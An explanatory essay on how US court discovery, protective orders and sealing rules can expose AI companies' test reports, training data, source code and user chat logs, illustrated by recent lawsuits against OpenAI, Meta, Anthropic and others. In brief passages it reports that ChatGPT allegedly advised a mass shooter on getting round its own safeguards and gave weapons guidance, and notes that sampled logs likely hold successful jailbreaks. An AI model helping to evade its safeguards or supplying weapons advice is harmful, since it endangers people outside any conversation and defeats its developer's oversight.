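# Court Discovery and Records Demands as a Route by Which Sensitive AI Information Leaks

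## How a company's private records become evidence

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit, after the complaint and before any trial, in which each side can compel the other side and outsiders to provide relevant records and testimony. In the United States, the lawyers run most of it, and a judge steps in mainly when they disagree. AI companies now go through discovery regularly. Authors have sued them over training data, rivals have sued them over market power and trade secrets, and bereaved families have sued them over a chatbot's replies to a killer.

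The records that come out this way can include source code, training data, the results of safety tests and details of a company's security. Competitors would pay for some of it. Some of it could help a criminal, and some would merely make the company look bad. Before the lawsuit, all of it sits behind the company's own defenses. Afterwards a copy also sits with the other side's law firm, perhaps with its experts, and sometimes in a court file that anyone can read. Lawyers, judges and AI developers disagree about how much this matters. (Lawsuits are not the only route, since shareholders can demand to inspect corporate records and regulators can order a company to produce documents without suing it.)

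All federal trial courts follow the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and most state courts have similar rules. The easiest way to understand them is to follow a single document through the process.

### A test report in the files

Suppose a company runs a dangerous-capability evaluation on a new chatbot before launch, to test whether the model can help with serious harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Two employees write a twelve-page report. They list the prompts that made the model give advice on homemade weapons, describe the training change that cut the failure rate, and attach a manager's comment that the launch date will not move. A year later, a chatbot user attacks several people, and the victims sue the company for negligence.

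The company does not have to volunteer the report. Each party must disclose some things without waiting for a request, but under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery* the only internal records a defendant must disclose at the start are, roughly, those it may use to support its own side. No defendant would use this report that way, so the victims have to request it.

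### The request

Rule 34 lets one party ask the other for any document or electronic record in its possession, custody or control, so long as the request describes each item "or category" with reasonable particularity. The victims' lawyers therefore need not know that the report exists. A request for "all tests of whether the chatbot gives advice on weapons" would cover the report and the emails and chat messages about it. No judge approves the request first. The lawyer who signs it certifies that it is not meant to harass anyone or run up costs, and the company has 30 days to answer in writing. The victims can also send the company up to 25 written questions, which it must answer under oath, and can question the two authors in person at a deposition.

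Suppose the company had hired an outside laboratory to run part of the test. The laboratory is not a party to the suit, so Rule 34 does not apply to it, but the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 45. Subpoena* does. A lawyer in the case can sign a subpoena without a judge's approval, but must notify the other parties before serving it. The laboratory then has at most 14 days to object in writing, and if it does, the lawyer must seek a court order to get the documents. A judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that calls for privileged material or imposes an undue burden. If the subpoena would expose confidential research or a trade secret (information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret), the judge may cancel it. The judge may instead order production on conditions, if the lawyer shows a substantial need and ensures that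 the laboratory is reasonably compensated. A lawyer can therefore seek the report from any contractor that has a copy, and the company may have to go to court itself to protect a document in somebody else's files.

### The objection

The company's lawyers will probably look first for privileged records, such as requests for legal advice, which the company can withhold altogether. They have to claim the privilege openly and describe each document well enough for the other side to judge the claim. Since amendments took effect in December 2025, Rule 26 has also required the two sides to discuss at the outset when and how they will list what they withhold (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, *Amendments to Federal Rules*, 2025). A related protection covers papers that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but the other side can overcome it by showing that it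 has a substantial need for them and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Neither protection covers a test that engineers ran to help decide on a launch.

Under Rule 26(b)(1), a party can obtain anything that is not privileged, is relevant to a claim or defense, and is proportional to the needs of the case, meaning worth its cost and burden. A judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information, their resources, how much the discovery would help resolve the issues, and whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit. These factors have been in their present form since December 2015. The Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies, in *Guidelines and Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments to Achieve Proportionality* (2015), noted that rulemakers had received more than 2,000 comments, including complaints that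 several of the factors were ambiguous. None of the factors concerns danger to people outside the case. A company that fears its test report would help somebody build a weapon has to argue that this is a kind of "burden" or raise the concern later.

An objection must be specific and must state whether the company is withholding anything because of it. If the lawyers cannot settle the matter, the victims can file a motion to compel under Rule 37. The court treats an evasive answer as a failure to answer, and the loser normally pays the winner's costs of the motion. If the company disobeys an order to produce records, the judge can treat the disputed facts as proved, strike the company's defenses, enter judgment against it or hold it in contempt.

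Two rulings involving OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, show how courts have handled these arguments. In *X Corp. v. Apple Inc.*, companies belonging to Elon Musk sued Apple and OpenAI over the deal that put ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. They wanted OpenAI's source code to prove that Apple could have integrated their own chatbot, Grok, as well. OpenAI had already produced technical documents on the relevant interfaces, and it offered to agree that neither side would rely on source code as evidence. In 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused to order production. He found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and the demand disproportionate even if the code were relevant. He added that before a court orders a party to give up material this sensitive, the requesting side must show that it tried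 to get the information it needs some other way.

A year earlier, OpenAI had lost a discovery dispute in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. Authors who alleged that the company had trained GPT-4 on their books asked for one entire training dataset. OpenAI offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more, arguing that full production would be burdensome and would expose the data "on a less secure system". The law firm Debevoise reported in *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) that a California federal court ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset. The court still took the security concern seriously, keeping the dataset's size and technical specifications out of the public file and telling the parties to submit an updated security protocol.

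The two rulings seem to differ because of what the material would prove. The dataset was the alleged infringement itself, whereas the source code bore only on a side question that could be settled with other evidence. The imaginary test report looks much more like the dataset. It is close to the best possible evidence of what the company knew before launch, so a relevance objection would very likely fail.

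### In the other side's hands

The company now sends the report to the victims' lawyers, who by default may show it to anyone. *Confidential Discovery* (Reagan, 2012) explains that parties presumptively have a right to share what they learn in discovery, including with reporters, and that the First Amendment partly protects this sharing. The guide was written for judges and published by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. The public, however, has no right to demand the material. The Supreme Court ruled in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984) that pretrial depositions and written questions "are not public components of a civil trial" (quoted in *Discovery materials*, Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press).

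This is why courts issue protective orders, which limit who may see material handed over in discovery and what they may do with it. Rule 26(c) lets a judge issue one for "good cause", which Reagan describes as a specific showing that disclosure would cause a clearly defined and serious injury; broad allegations of harm are not enough. In large cases, however, judges often sign a blanket order under which each side marks its own documents confidential on a good-faith belief that they qualify, and nobody has to justify a marking until somebody challenges it. So the company can probably mark all twelve pages confidential without proving anything about them.

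Judges do not always approve orders that both sides have agreed on. In the music industry's copyright case against the AI song generator Suno, Magistrate Judge Levenson (2025) refused to sign the agreed order until the parties revised it.

Sometimes a company worries about the opposing party itself seeing its records. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that in October 2026 a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to give Apple some documents on a fast schedule. Apple accuses OpenAI of using former Apple employees to get at secret information. In such cases courts use the label "attorneys' eyes only", which keeps a document from the other side but lets its outside lawyers and approved experts see it.

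Most documents go no further than this. *Discovering Discovery*, a 2007 article in the University of Colorado's law review, found that settlements and pretrial rulings end the vast majority of federal cases, and that rule changes since 1980 have made the most important parts of discovery private. Courts used to keep discovery papers in their own files but ordinarily no longer do. When Diane Bond sued Chicago police officers, the city turned over a mass of citizen complaints in discovery under a protective order, and neither side filed them with the court. After the case settled, the journalist Jamie Kalven tried to intervene and have the order lifted, but the Seventh Circuit ruled against him in *Diane Bond v. Edwin Utreras* (2009). "Unfiled discovery is private, not public," the judges wrote. If the chatbot's victims settle at this point, the test report may never become public.

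### In the court file

Suppose instead that the company asks for summary judgment, a ruling that decides the case without a trial, and argues that it had no reason to expect the attack. The victims' lawyers attach the test report to their reply, which makes it a court record, though they may not attach all of it. In *Filing of Discovery Documents*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee tells lawyers to file only the excerpts directly relevant to the question at hand. Here, that might mean the failure rate and the manager's comment without the list of prompts.

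Sealing a filed document keeps it out of the public record, but marking a document confidential is not enough to get it sealed. The main rule for AI companies comes from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. A party that wants to seal a record there must give "compelling reasons" and support them with facts, "without relying on hypothesis or conjecture". The judge then weighs those reasons against the public's interest in seeing what courts do. The good-cause standard still applies to papers attached to side disputes, such as a disagreement over discovery.

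Until 2016 the line between the two standards was unclear. Car owners had sued Chrysler over an allegedly defective part and asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order that would have made the company warn its customers. Both sides filed confidential documents with that motion, and the trial judge kept them sealed on a showing of good cause, reasoning that the motion could not finally decide any issue. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group, LLC*. The majority held that the standard depends on whether the motion is "more than tangentially related to the merits" of the case. A dissenting judge thought that this would gut Rule 26(c). The majority replied that other appeals courts already took much the same approach. The Second Circuit, for instance, places documents on a continuum, with strong public access for those that help determine the parties'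 rights and almost none for those merely exchanged in discovery.

An agreement between the parties does not guarantee that filed documents stay secret either. In a suit against the city of Honolulu, a magistrate judge approved a protective order that the parties had drafted. The city and the federal government later tried to use it to keep filed documents secret, but they lost in the 2006 *Kamakana* decision, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Public access right trumps parties' secrecy agreement*. Plaintiffs have to meet the same burden. The Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld a trial judge's refusal to seal audio and video exhibits that two plaintiffs had filed with their own motion for summary judgment.

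### At trial

Few cases reach trial. At least 30 days before trial, each side must list the exhibits it may use, and the other side then has 14 days to object. Some courts also require the documents to go into the public file. For example, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Local Rule 26-2* requires a party that expects to use discovery material at trial to file the relevant parts when the trial starts. A strong presumption of public access covers evidence the judge admits, so once a lawyer has shown the manager's comment to a jury, anyone in the gallery can report it. To prevent that, the company would need the judge to seal the exhibit or clear the courtroom, and judges seldom clear the courtroom.

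At every stage, a company also has a less drastic way to avoid producing a document. It can concede the point the document would prove, since under Rule 36 an admission settles the matter for that case. OpenAI made a somewhat similar offer in the Texas dispute, where it was willing to give up arguments that depended on its source code to avoid producing the code. For the imaginary company, the concession would be much more damaging, because it would have to admit that it knew.

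### Why American discovery reaches so far

In most of continental Europe a judge directs the gathering of evidence, and a party that wants a document from its opponent generally has to identify it fairly closely. No country in the European Union has discovery rules as broad as the American federal rules. Britain and Canada share the common-law tradition, but their judges have turned down American requests for help with pretrial discovery. Foreign critics object to the combination of requests for whole categories of documents, questioning of witnesses long before trial, demands on third parties, and a loose standard of relevance. Under Rule 26 a party can obtain documents that would not be admissible as evidence. Some countries have passed blocking statutes that restrict the export of documents for foreign lawsuits, and Article 23 of the Hague Evidence Convention allows a state to refuse requests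 for pretrial discovery of documents.

This also affects foreign litigants, because the largest AI developers outside China are American and foreigners can sue them in American courts. In February 2026 an 18-year-old ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The province, survivors and victims' families sued OpenAI in a federal court in California.

### Money, danger and embarrassment

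The Tumbler Ridge litigation also involved more than one kind of sensitive information. OpenAI fought to keep the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT sealed. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the company had not shown compelling reasons to seal them, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found a blanket request especially inappropriate when the press had already published much of the material, and on December 8 she ordered the release of most of the logs. She made an exception for conversations with tactical advice and guidance on making explosives or other weapons, which the parties may propose to file under seal.

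Most of what she ordered released is embarrassing to the company, and the law protects this kind of secret least. Rule 26(c) mentions embarrassment, but Reagan notes that a business must show the embarrassment would significantly harm its competitive and financial position. Embarrassment counts for even less when records are filed with the court. In an opinion on Justia, a legal database, a trial judge summarized the Ninth Circuit's position that embarrassment, incrimination or exposure to more lawsuits does not by itself justify sealing.

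The weapons advice is dangerous in the wrong hands, but it may have no commercial value, and the people its release would endanger are not parties to the case. Rule 26(c) does not directly address them. In Tumbler Ridge, the plaintiffs asked for the narrow redactions, but plaintiffs in another case might not.

Confidentiality rules best suit commercially valuable information, such as OpenAI's source code in the Texas dispute. Rule 26(c) expressly covers trade secrets and confidential research, and the Supreme Court has long accepted that courts may withhold business information that would hurt a litigant's competitive standing.

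Real documents mix embarrassing, valuable and dangerous information. *Mother Jones* magazine reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter on getting round its own safeguards, which is embarrassing for OpenAI and also a hint to anyone else who wants to try. The dataset in *Tremblay* was valuable, and the plaintiffs said that OpenAI had already produced two others containing pirated copies of their books. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are valuable and dangerous because whoever has them can run the model without its developer's controls. In the imaginary twelve-page test report, the training change is valuable, the prompts are dangerous, and the manager's comment is embarrassing. A judge could black out the prompts and release the comment, but only if somebody goes through the report line by line, which a blanket order postpones.

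Some people think ordinary protective orders are enough to protect AI secrets in discovery, because courts have long experience guarding valuable secrets and can tighten the terms when needed. Others think some AI secrets need stronger protection, because their release could hurt people far outside the case and no penalty can retrieve a leaked copy. Still others, including the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, think court secrecy is the greater danger, because companies allowed to mark nearly everything confidential can hide hazards from the public and from other victims.

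## What AI lawsuits have brought out so far

Lawsuits against AI companies have run long enough to give some idea of what discovery brings out. Most of the public evidence comes from four disputes: Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, authors' copyright cases against Meta and Anthropic, news publishers' demand for ChatGPT conversations, and Apple's suit over OpenAI's hardware plans. In all four, the opposing lawyers have probably seen much more than the public has, so it helps to distinguish what was disclosed to them from what became public.

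### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its first years and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued, accusing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a money-making business without his knowledge. OpenAI told the court that the suit might be a ruse to learn about its technology through discovery, and asked it to supervise his requests closely, as Fortune (2024) reported.

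In 2025, lawyers on both sides of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI questioned most of the people who had run the company, including Altman, Brockman, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the former technology chief Mira Murati. They also questioned two former board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In January 2026, with a jury trial approaching, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of these depositions. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), based on the journalist Alex Heath's reading of those pages, opens with a message about how much Musk's public attacks on OpenAI hurt, which is fairly typical of the material.

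Nobody can take such papers back once they are on the docket. A user of the forum LessWrong posted one witness's testimony in plain text, as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, to make it easier to read and discuss. That copy would stay online even if a judge later sealed the original.

The most personal document was Brockman's diary. Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, thought the newly public entries and Brockman's deposition about them would be a major problem for the defendants. Musk's lawyers quoted an entry from November 2017 to argue that the other founders had secretly planned to abandon the charity. OpenAI replied publicly with *The truth Elon left out*, which set extracts from Musk's filing beside its own account of the same events. To make its case, it volunteered more internal history, including how Musk had asked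 it in early 2017 to send people to help fix Tesla's self-driving program. When an opponent's selective filing puts a few of a company's sentences in the newspapers, the company may decide to publish many more itself, and protective orders do not address this.

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The exhibits came out gradually, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) kept a running list of them, mostly emails, photos and corporate documents from OpenAI's earliest days. Brockman had to testify that his share of the company was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer then asked him about a line in the diary from 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports the exchange.

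Jurors also heard about safety, where one might expect dangerous information to come out. Murati testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had misled her about whether a new model had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, which vets OpenAI's riskier launches (Particle.news, *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*). Toner testified that OpenAI's board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, noted Toner's remark that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". Toner added that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, also testified for Musk. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, counted her among three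 witnesses that day who suggested that the company was not properly following its mission.

The jury also heard testimony that a version of GPT-4 went into use in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* had reported a former employee's claim that Microsoft had quietly tested an unreleased GPT-4 there, inside its Bing search engine. The lawsuit added sworn testimony from several former insiders. This helps people who want to know whether AI companies follow their own safety procedures, because such testimony is much harder for OpenAI to dispute than the claims of an anonymous or disgruntled source.

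All of this is embarrassing, but hardly any of it is dangerous. Knowing that a committee met too late does not help an attacker. The witnesses talked about who had approved what, and the public reports of their testimony contain no test prompts, descriptions of a model's weak points or information about how OpenAI guards its systems. Competitors could not use much of it either, because the most important emails were at least eight years old.

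The subject of the case probably explains this better than any confidentiality rule does. Musk's claims depended on what the founders had promised each other and when they changed their minds. Before the jury came in, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Keeping a trial to its subject also keeps out irrelevant secrets. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU's *Live updates*), but OpenAI's papers stayed public.

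OpenAI had feared that Musk's own AI company would learn technical information from the suit. Nothing on the public record suggests that it did, but the record cannot settle the question because it excludes any material OpenAI gave Musk's lawyers that was never filed in court.

### Training data at Meta and Anthropic

The copyright cases came closer to the companies' technical work, because the authors were suing over how the companies had built their models. Developers guard their training data closely, partly because choosing it well is one of the main ways to improve a model.

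In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors accused Meta of training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Late in 2024 their lawyers asked to amend the complaint and attached internal Meta messages. Meta asked to keep large parts of the papers sealed, and in January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria refused. He wrote that the request was "designed to avoid negative publicity", not to protect business information that competitors could exploit. He warned that if Meta made another request that broad, he would unseal everything.

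The messages and memos that followed showed that Meta's staff worried about LibGen, an online "shadow library" of free pirated books. According to one memo, the AI team got approval to use it after the question went to "MZ", presumably Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. The memo's conditions included never mentioning LibGen in public. According to another passage, press coverage of a pirated dataset could weaken Meta's position with regulators. One engineer wrote that downloading the files from a company laptop didn't feel right. In a later filing, the authors' lawyers cited emails to argue that Meta had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes from shadow libraries.

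The material described so far is embarrassing, and Judge Chhabria treated it that way. But the *Kadrey* papers also included information that Meta's competitors would have liked to have. Meta had forecast that generative AI would bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in revenue by 2035. In October 2023, a senior manager had told a colleague that 64,000 AI chips were on the way and that the goal had to be GPT-4. Meta's researchers had also run ablation tests, in which a developer changes one part of the training data and measures the effect on the model. Business Insider reported in 2025 that adding LibGen books had raised Llama's scores on some question-answering tests by a few percent.

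That last disclosure is the nearest thing in these four disputes to a public leak of an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or know-how that makes models better or cheaper. It revealed little. By 2025 everybody in the field already believed that books were good training data, and competitors learned roughly how much books helped one family of models that was by then out of date. The disclosure came out in the ordinary course of the lawsuit, because the plaintiffs needed to show that Meta had gained something from their books and the ablation tests were evidence of the gain.

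The papers also showed that Meta employees had discussed training the models to refuse requests with a high copyright risk, such as one for the opening pages of a Harry Potter novel. This might mildly help somebody trying to extract books from Llama. Releasing a similar memo about refusals on pathogens would have been much more serious, and the sealing rules would not have automatically given it more protection.

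Meta won the main part of the case in June 2025, when Judge Chhabria ruled that, on the evidence before him, its training was fair use, the exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the books used to train the Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled the same month that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not.

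Much of what the public first learned came from Alsup's opinion. He wrote that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and that in 2024 it had hired a former head of partnerships from Google's book-scanning project and asked him to get "all the books in the world". The company then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. These details became public without either party leaking them, because a judge has to describe what happened to explain a ruling.

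Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, but lawyers had already filed many of the documents with the court. In January 2026, months after the settlement, the court unsealed more than 4,000 pages. In them, *The Washington Post* found an internal plan called Project Panama, an effort to "destructively scan" all the books in the world. According to the plan, the company did not want anybody to know about it. A co-founder had argued that books could teach a model to write well, while internet text would teach it to write badly.

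A competitor might have paid for the plan in early 2024, when buying and scanning used books by the million was an unusual idea with a clear legal advantage. By 2026 Alsup had already explained it in a published opinion, so the later papers mostly supplied color. This happened in both copyright cases. A lawsuit takes a year or two to bring out a document, and in AI a year or two destroys most of a secret's commercial value. (It does not do the same for a secret about how to make a weapon.)

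### Twenty million conversations

The New York litigation over ChatGPT logs led to the largest transfer of AI records yet ordered in a lawsuit, and almost none of those records have become public. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers and authors joined. They allege that ChatGPT reproduces their work, and they sought the logs to see how often it does so for real users.

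The first dispute was over deleted conversations. OpenAI normally removed a conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall were especially likely to delete the evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws would require it to delete. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein, who reviews Wang's rulings, left the order in place in June.

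The order did not cover enterprise customers or customers whose contracts ruled out storage. OpenAI said that it kept the saved logs separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access them. The two sides eventually agreed to end OpenAI's duty to save new logs as of September 26, 2025, except for some from accounts the publishers had identified. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

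For about four and a half months, OpenAI held a store of conversations that would not otherwise have existed. The preservation order therefore added to the risk of a leak before opposing lawyers had read any of them. There is no report of anyone breaking into the store, but a duty to preserve evidence prevents a company from using one of its simplest security measures, deleting data it does not need.

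The second dispute was over which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers asked for 120 million, and OpenAI said a random sample of 20 million would be enough. When the publishers accepted, OpenAI offered instead to run its own search of the sample and produce only the conversations that touched on the publishers' work. Wang rejected this on November 7, 2025, and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing names and other identifying details.

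OpenAI argued publicly that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and that people tell ChatGPT very private things. If the figure is right, the sample holds at most about 2,000 relevant conversations, which seems a strong argument that the demand was disproportionate. But the publishers also wanted to know what the other conversations were about. OpenAI's fair use defense depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for and whether it replaces the originals, and nobody can tell how common copying is from the copied examples alone. In December 2025 Wang refused to reconsider. She thought that conversations without any copied text could still bear on fair use, and that the reduced sample size, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order were enough to protect users.

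OpenAI appealed to Judge Stein, who upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. He found that she had weighed the users' privacy properly. OpenAI had relied on an older case about secretly recorded telephone calls, but Stein said that ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and that nobody disputed OpenAI's right to hold the logs. He added that no rule obliged a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

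A California magistrate judge had already made a similar order on a smaller scale, requiring Anthropic to give music publishers a sample of 5 million prompts and replies. The New York court has been willing to go further into private communications than that. In an earlier dispute the *Times* wanted direct messages that employees had sent on X, the social network. OpenAI argued that it had no control over them, because a California law forbids employers to ask for access to their employees' social media accounts. Wang ordered production, at least in part, of what the SDNY Blog, which follows the New York federal court, described as messages no earlier court had considered under that law. (The same litigation also produced a ruling on whether OpenAI could withhold Slack messages as privileged.)

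The conversations are a mix of the embarrassing, the valuable and the dangerous. Most of the embarrassment would fall on users, who are not parties to the case and mostly do not know whether their words are in the sample. A competitor could learn in detail what customers want from 20 million real conversations. A random sample of that size also very likely contains some attempts to get weapons advice or get past the safeguards, a few of them successful, and removing names does not make those any less dangerous.

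The publishers' lawyers and experts have, or can get, access to the whole sample. The public has seen none of it beyond what lawyers may quote in filings. Whether the sample leaks therefore depends on whether the protective order holds, and so far there is no public sign that it has failed.

### Apple v. Liu and OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit is the one in which two companies competing for the same market demand each other's records. OpenAI wants to sell a consumer device, and Apple alleges that former employees took hardware secrets to help it do so. On July 10, 2026, Apple sued two of them, Chang Liu and Tang Tan, along with OpenAI and its hardware company, io Products. In its complaint, Apple (2026) describes Liu as a senior electrical engineer who spent eight years on some of its most sensitive products and left for OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI responds in *Apple is getting this wrong* that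 Apple manages system access badly when people leave, so former employees still have its files without wanting them or even knowing they have them. OpenAI also says Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information.

Like every company suing over stolen secrets, Apple first had to say what the secrets were. According to Cult of Mac, it argued that a detailed description in a public filing would reveal what it wanted to protect, and that such detail belonged in discovery. It did give the defendants a preliminary list, so the first confidential information disclosed in the case probably went from Apple to the company it accuses of stealing from it.

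Discovery normally takes months to get going, but Apple asked for some of it early, to support its request for a preliminary injunction. On October 13 Judge Edward Davila granted part of what it wanted. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) goes through the order in detail. The defendants had 14 days to hand over:

- the forensic images (complete copies of devices) that they had already collected;
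- the guides, scripts and presentations that they used to interview Apple employees for hardware jobs;
- Liu's conversations since January 1, 2026, with a colleague, Alyssa Peng, on the messaging service LINE.

Anything already collected for the lawsuit was due in five days. Apple could also question Liu, Tan, Peng and a representative of the companies under oath.

Judge Davila refused to order fast production of all documents about OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries for consumer devices, leaving Apple's request for ordinary discovery. He put off every request that used the phrase "Apple Originated Information", which he called "amorphous as currently defined", and gave Apple five days to submit a tighter definition. The defendants had complained that Apple wanted to "rummage" through a competitor's files. He thought this complaint was "not entirely frivolous"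 for some of the requests, but that it ignored the list of secrets Apple had already provided.

Davila hurried because evidence could be lost. The two sides' forensic experts disagree about Liu's devices. Apple's expert concluded that in March 2026 Liu had used a file containing a trade secret, and that he had later told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored". The defendants' expert reported no evidence that Liu had used such a file with any AI platform. Davila did not decide who was right, but he found it a fair concern that logs and other traces could disappear.

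OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. On October 27 Apple won a second ruling, described by Mendes (2026) in *Apple wins expanded access to evidence in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit*. The ruling covered more detail on how OpenAI recruits and how its employees use devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

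A device image copies everything on an engineer's laptop, so one made to look for Apple's files will also pick up OpenAI's own plans, passwords and messages. Lawyers usually have a forensic expert search the image for agreed items, so that the other side sees only the results. Without that step, a narrow request about one file can expose everything on the machine.

Almost all of this information is commercially valuable. Details about batteries and metal finishes have no bearing on whether a model is safe, and leaking them would mainly hurt the company that owned the secret. Lowenstein Sandler's *Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans* suggests that Apple's biggest threat to OpenAI is an injunction, which could force OpenAI to pause, rework or abandon parts of its device program.

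The public has learned about the allegations but very little about the secrets. It has seen the complaint, the judge's orders (with one person's name redacted) and the parties' arguments about each other's conduct. Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026) suggested that discovery could force two secretive companies to reveal how they recruit, develop hardware and protect confidential information. Discovery has since revealed some information about recruiting, though mostly to lawyers. More will come out. Apple made another detailed filing at the end of November about how it thinks the theft happened, and AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026) reports that the trial is scheduled for that month.

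In October OpenAI made a similar accusation in return, telling the court that a former employee who went to Apple had taken confidential files about an unreleased product. It asked for time to investigate and perhaps file claims (Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). It alleges that the person sent more than a hundred files to personal accounts. Apple replied that it could not find any OpenAI confidential information. If either company is right, an employee took its secrets long before lawyers requested them.

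### What has not come out

None of these four disputes has made public a company's model weights or details of how it protects its systems against theft, and there are no public reports of either leaking through discovery in any other AI case. The insights that have come out, such as Meta's ablation results and Anthropic's theory about books, are minor and mostly out of date.

The absence of weights is the easiest to explain, because hardly any claim so far has needed them as evidence. An author who wants to prove copying needs the training data and the model's replies, and Musk needed old emails. The files are also very large, and a lawyer could do little with them without specialist help and expensive computers. The best-known leak of weights did not involve a lawsuit. In early 2023, Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted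 it on the forum 4chan.

A request for security details would be natural in a suit over a data breach, or over a model stolen through carelessness, but no such case against a leading AI developer has yet gone far enough to test this. Source code has come closer to being disclosed. OpenAI avoided handing it over in the Texas case brought by Musk's companies because it was not relevant enough, so the court never had to find out how well a protective order would have kept it secret.

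The public record is limited as evidence of safety, since people outside a case see only what somebody files, unseals, quotes or leaks to a reporter. The docket would not show an expert witness mentioning a useful training trick to a friend at another company, or a hacker quietly copying a law firm's files. Algorithmic insights are especially hard to trace because one can fit in a sentence and a competitor could plausibly have thought of it independently. The absence of publicly known leaks is therefore fairly good evidence that weights have not leaked, as somebody would probably notice them in circulation, but rather weak evidence that know-how has not.

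These four lawsuits concern broken promises, copied books and hardware secrets, so the dangerous parts of an AI company's files have mostly been irrelevant. Those parts are more relevant in the newer suits by people whom a chatbot's user has hurt. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, for example, the plaintiffs may have good reason to ask for the tests that OpenAI ran on its model beforehand, and no judge could exclude those tests as irrelevant.

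## The view that ordinary protective orders are enough

When an AI company's safety tests or training data matter to a lawsuit, the judge usually has to decide who may read them and under what conditions. Many judges and litigators think courts already know how to do this. Technology companies have sued each other for decades over patents and stolen trade secrets, and in those cases their lawyers have had to study the other side's designs and source code.

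Lavenue, Myles and Nielsen (2024), writing in a legal trade magazine, note that source code is sometimes the "crown jewel" of a company's assets, so experts often have to travel to a designated place, frequently a lawyer's office, to read it. Much of this protection is now routine in court. According to a guide for judges from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, many federal courts that hear a lot of patent cases have a default protective order that takes effect when a case begins or soon after. The US District Court for the Northern District of West Virginia has a standard form with a separate label for source code. In *Philips North America LLC v. Global Medical Imaging, LLC* (2022), a federal court approved three levels of secrecy for two competitors' records and called such orders standard in trade-secret cases.

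AI companies have agreed to much the same terms. Lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft signed the order that covers the New York authors' cases, and Anthropic's lawyers signed a similar set of rules in *Bartz*. This is fair evidence that the companies find the terms tolerable, but not proof, since a defendant who refuses to agree may get worse terms from the judge.

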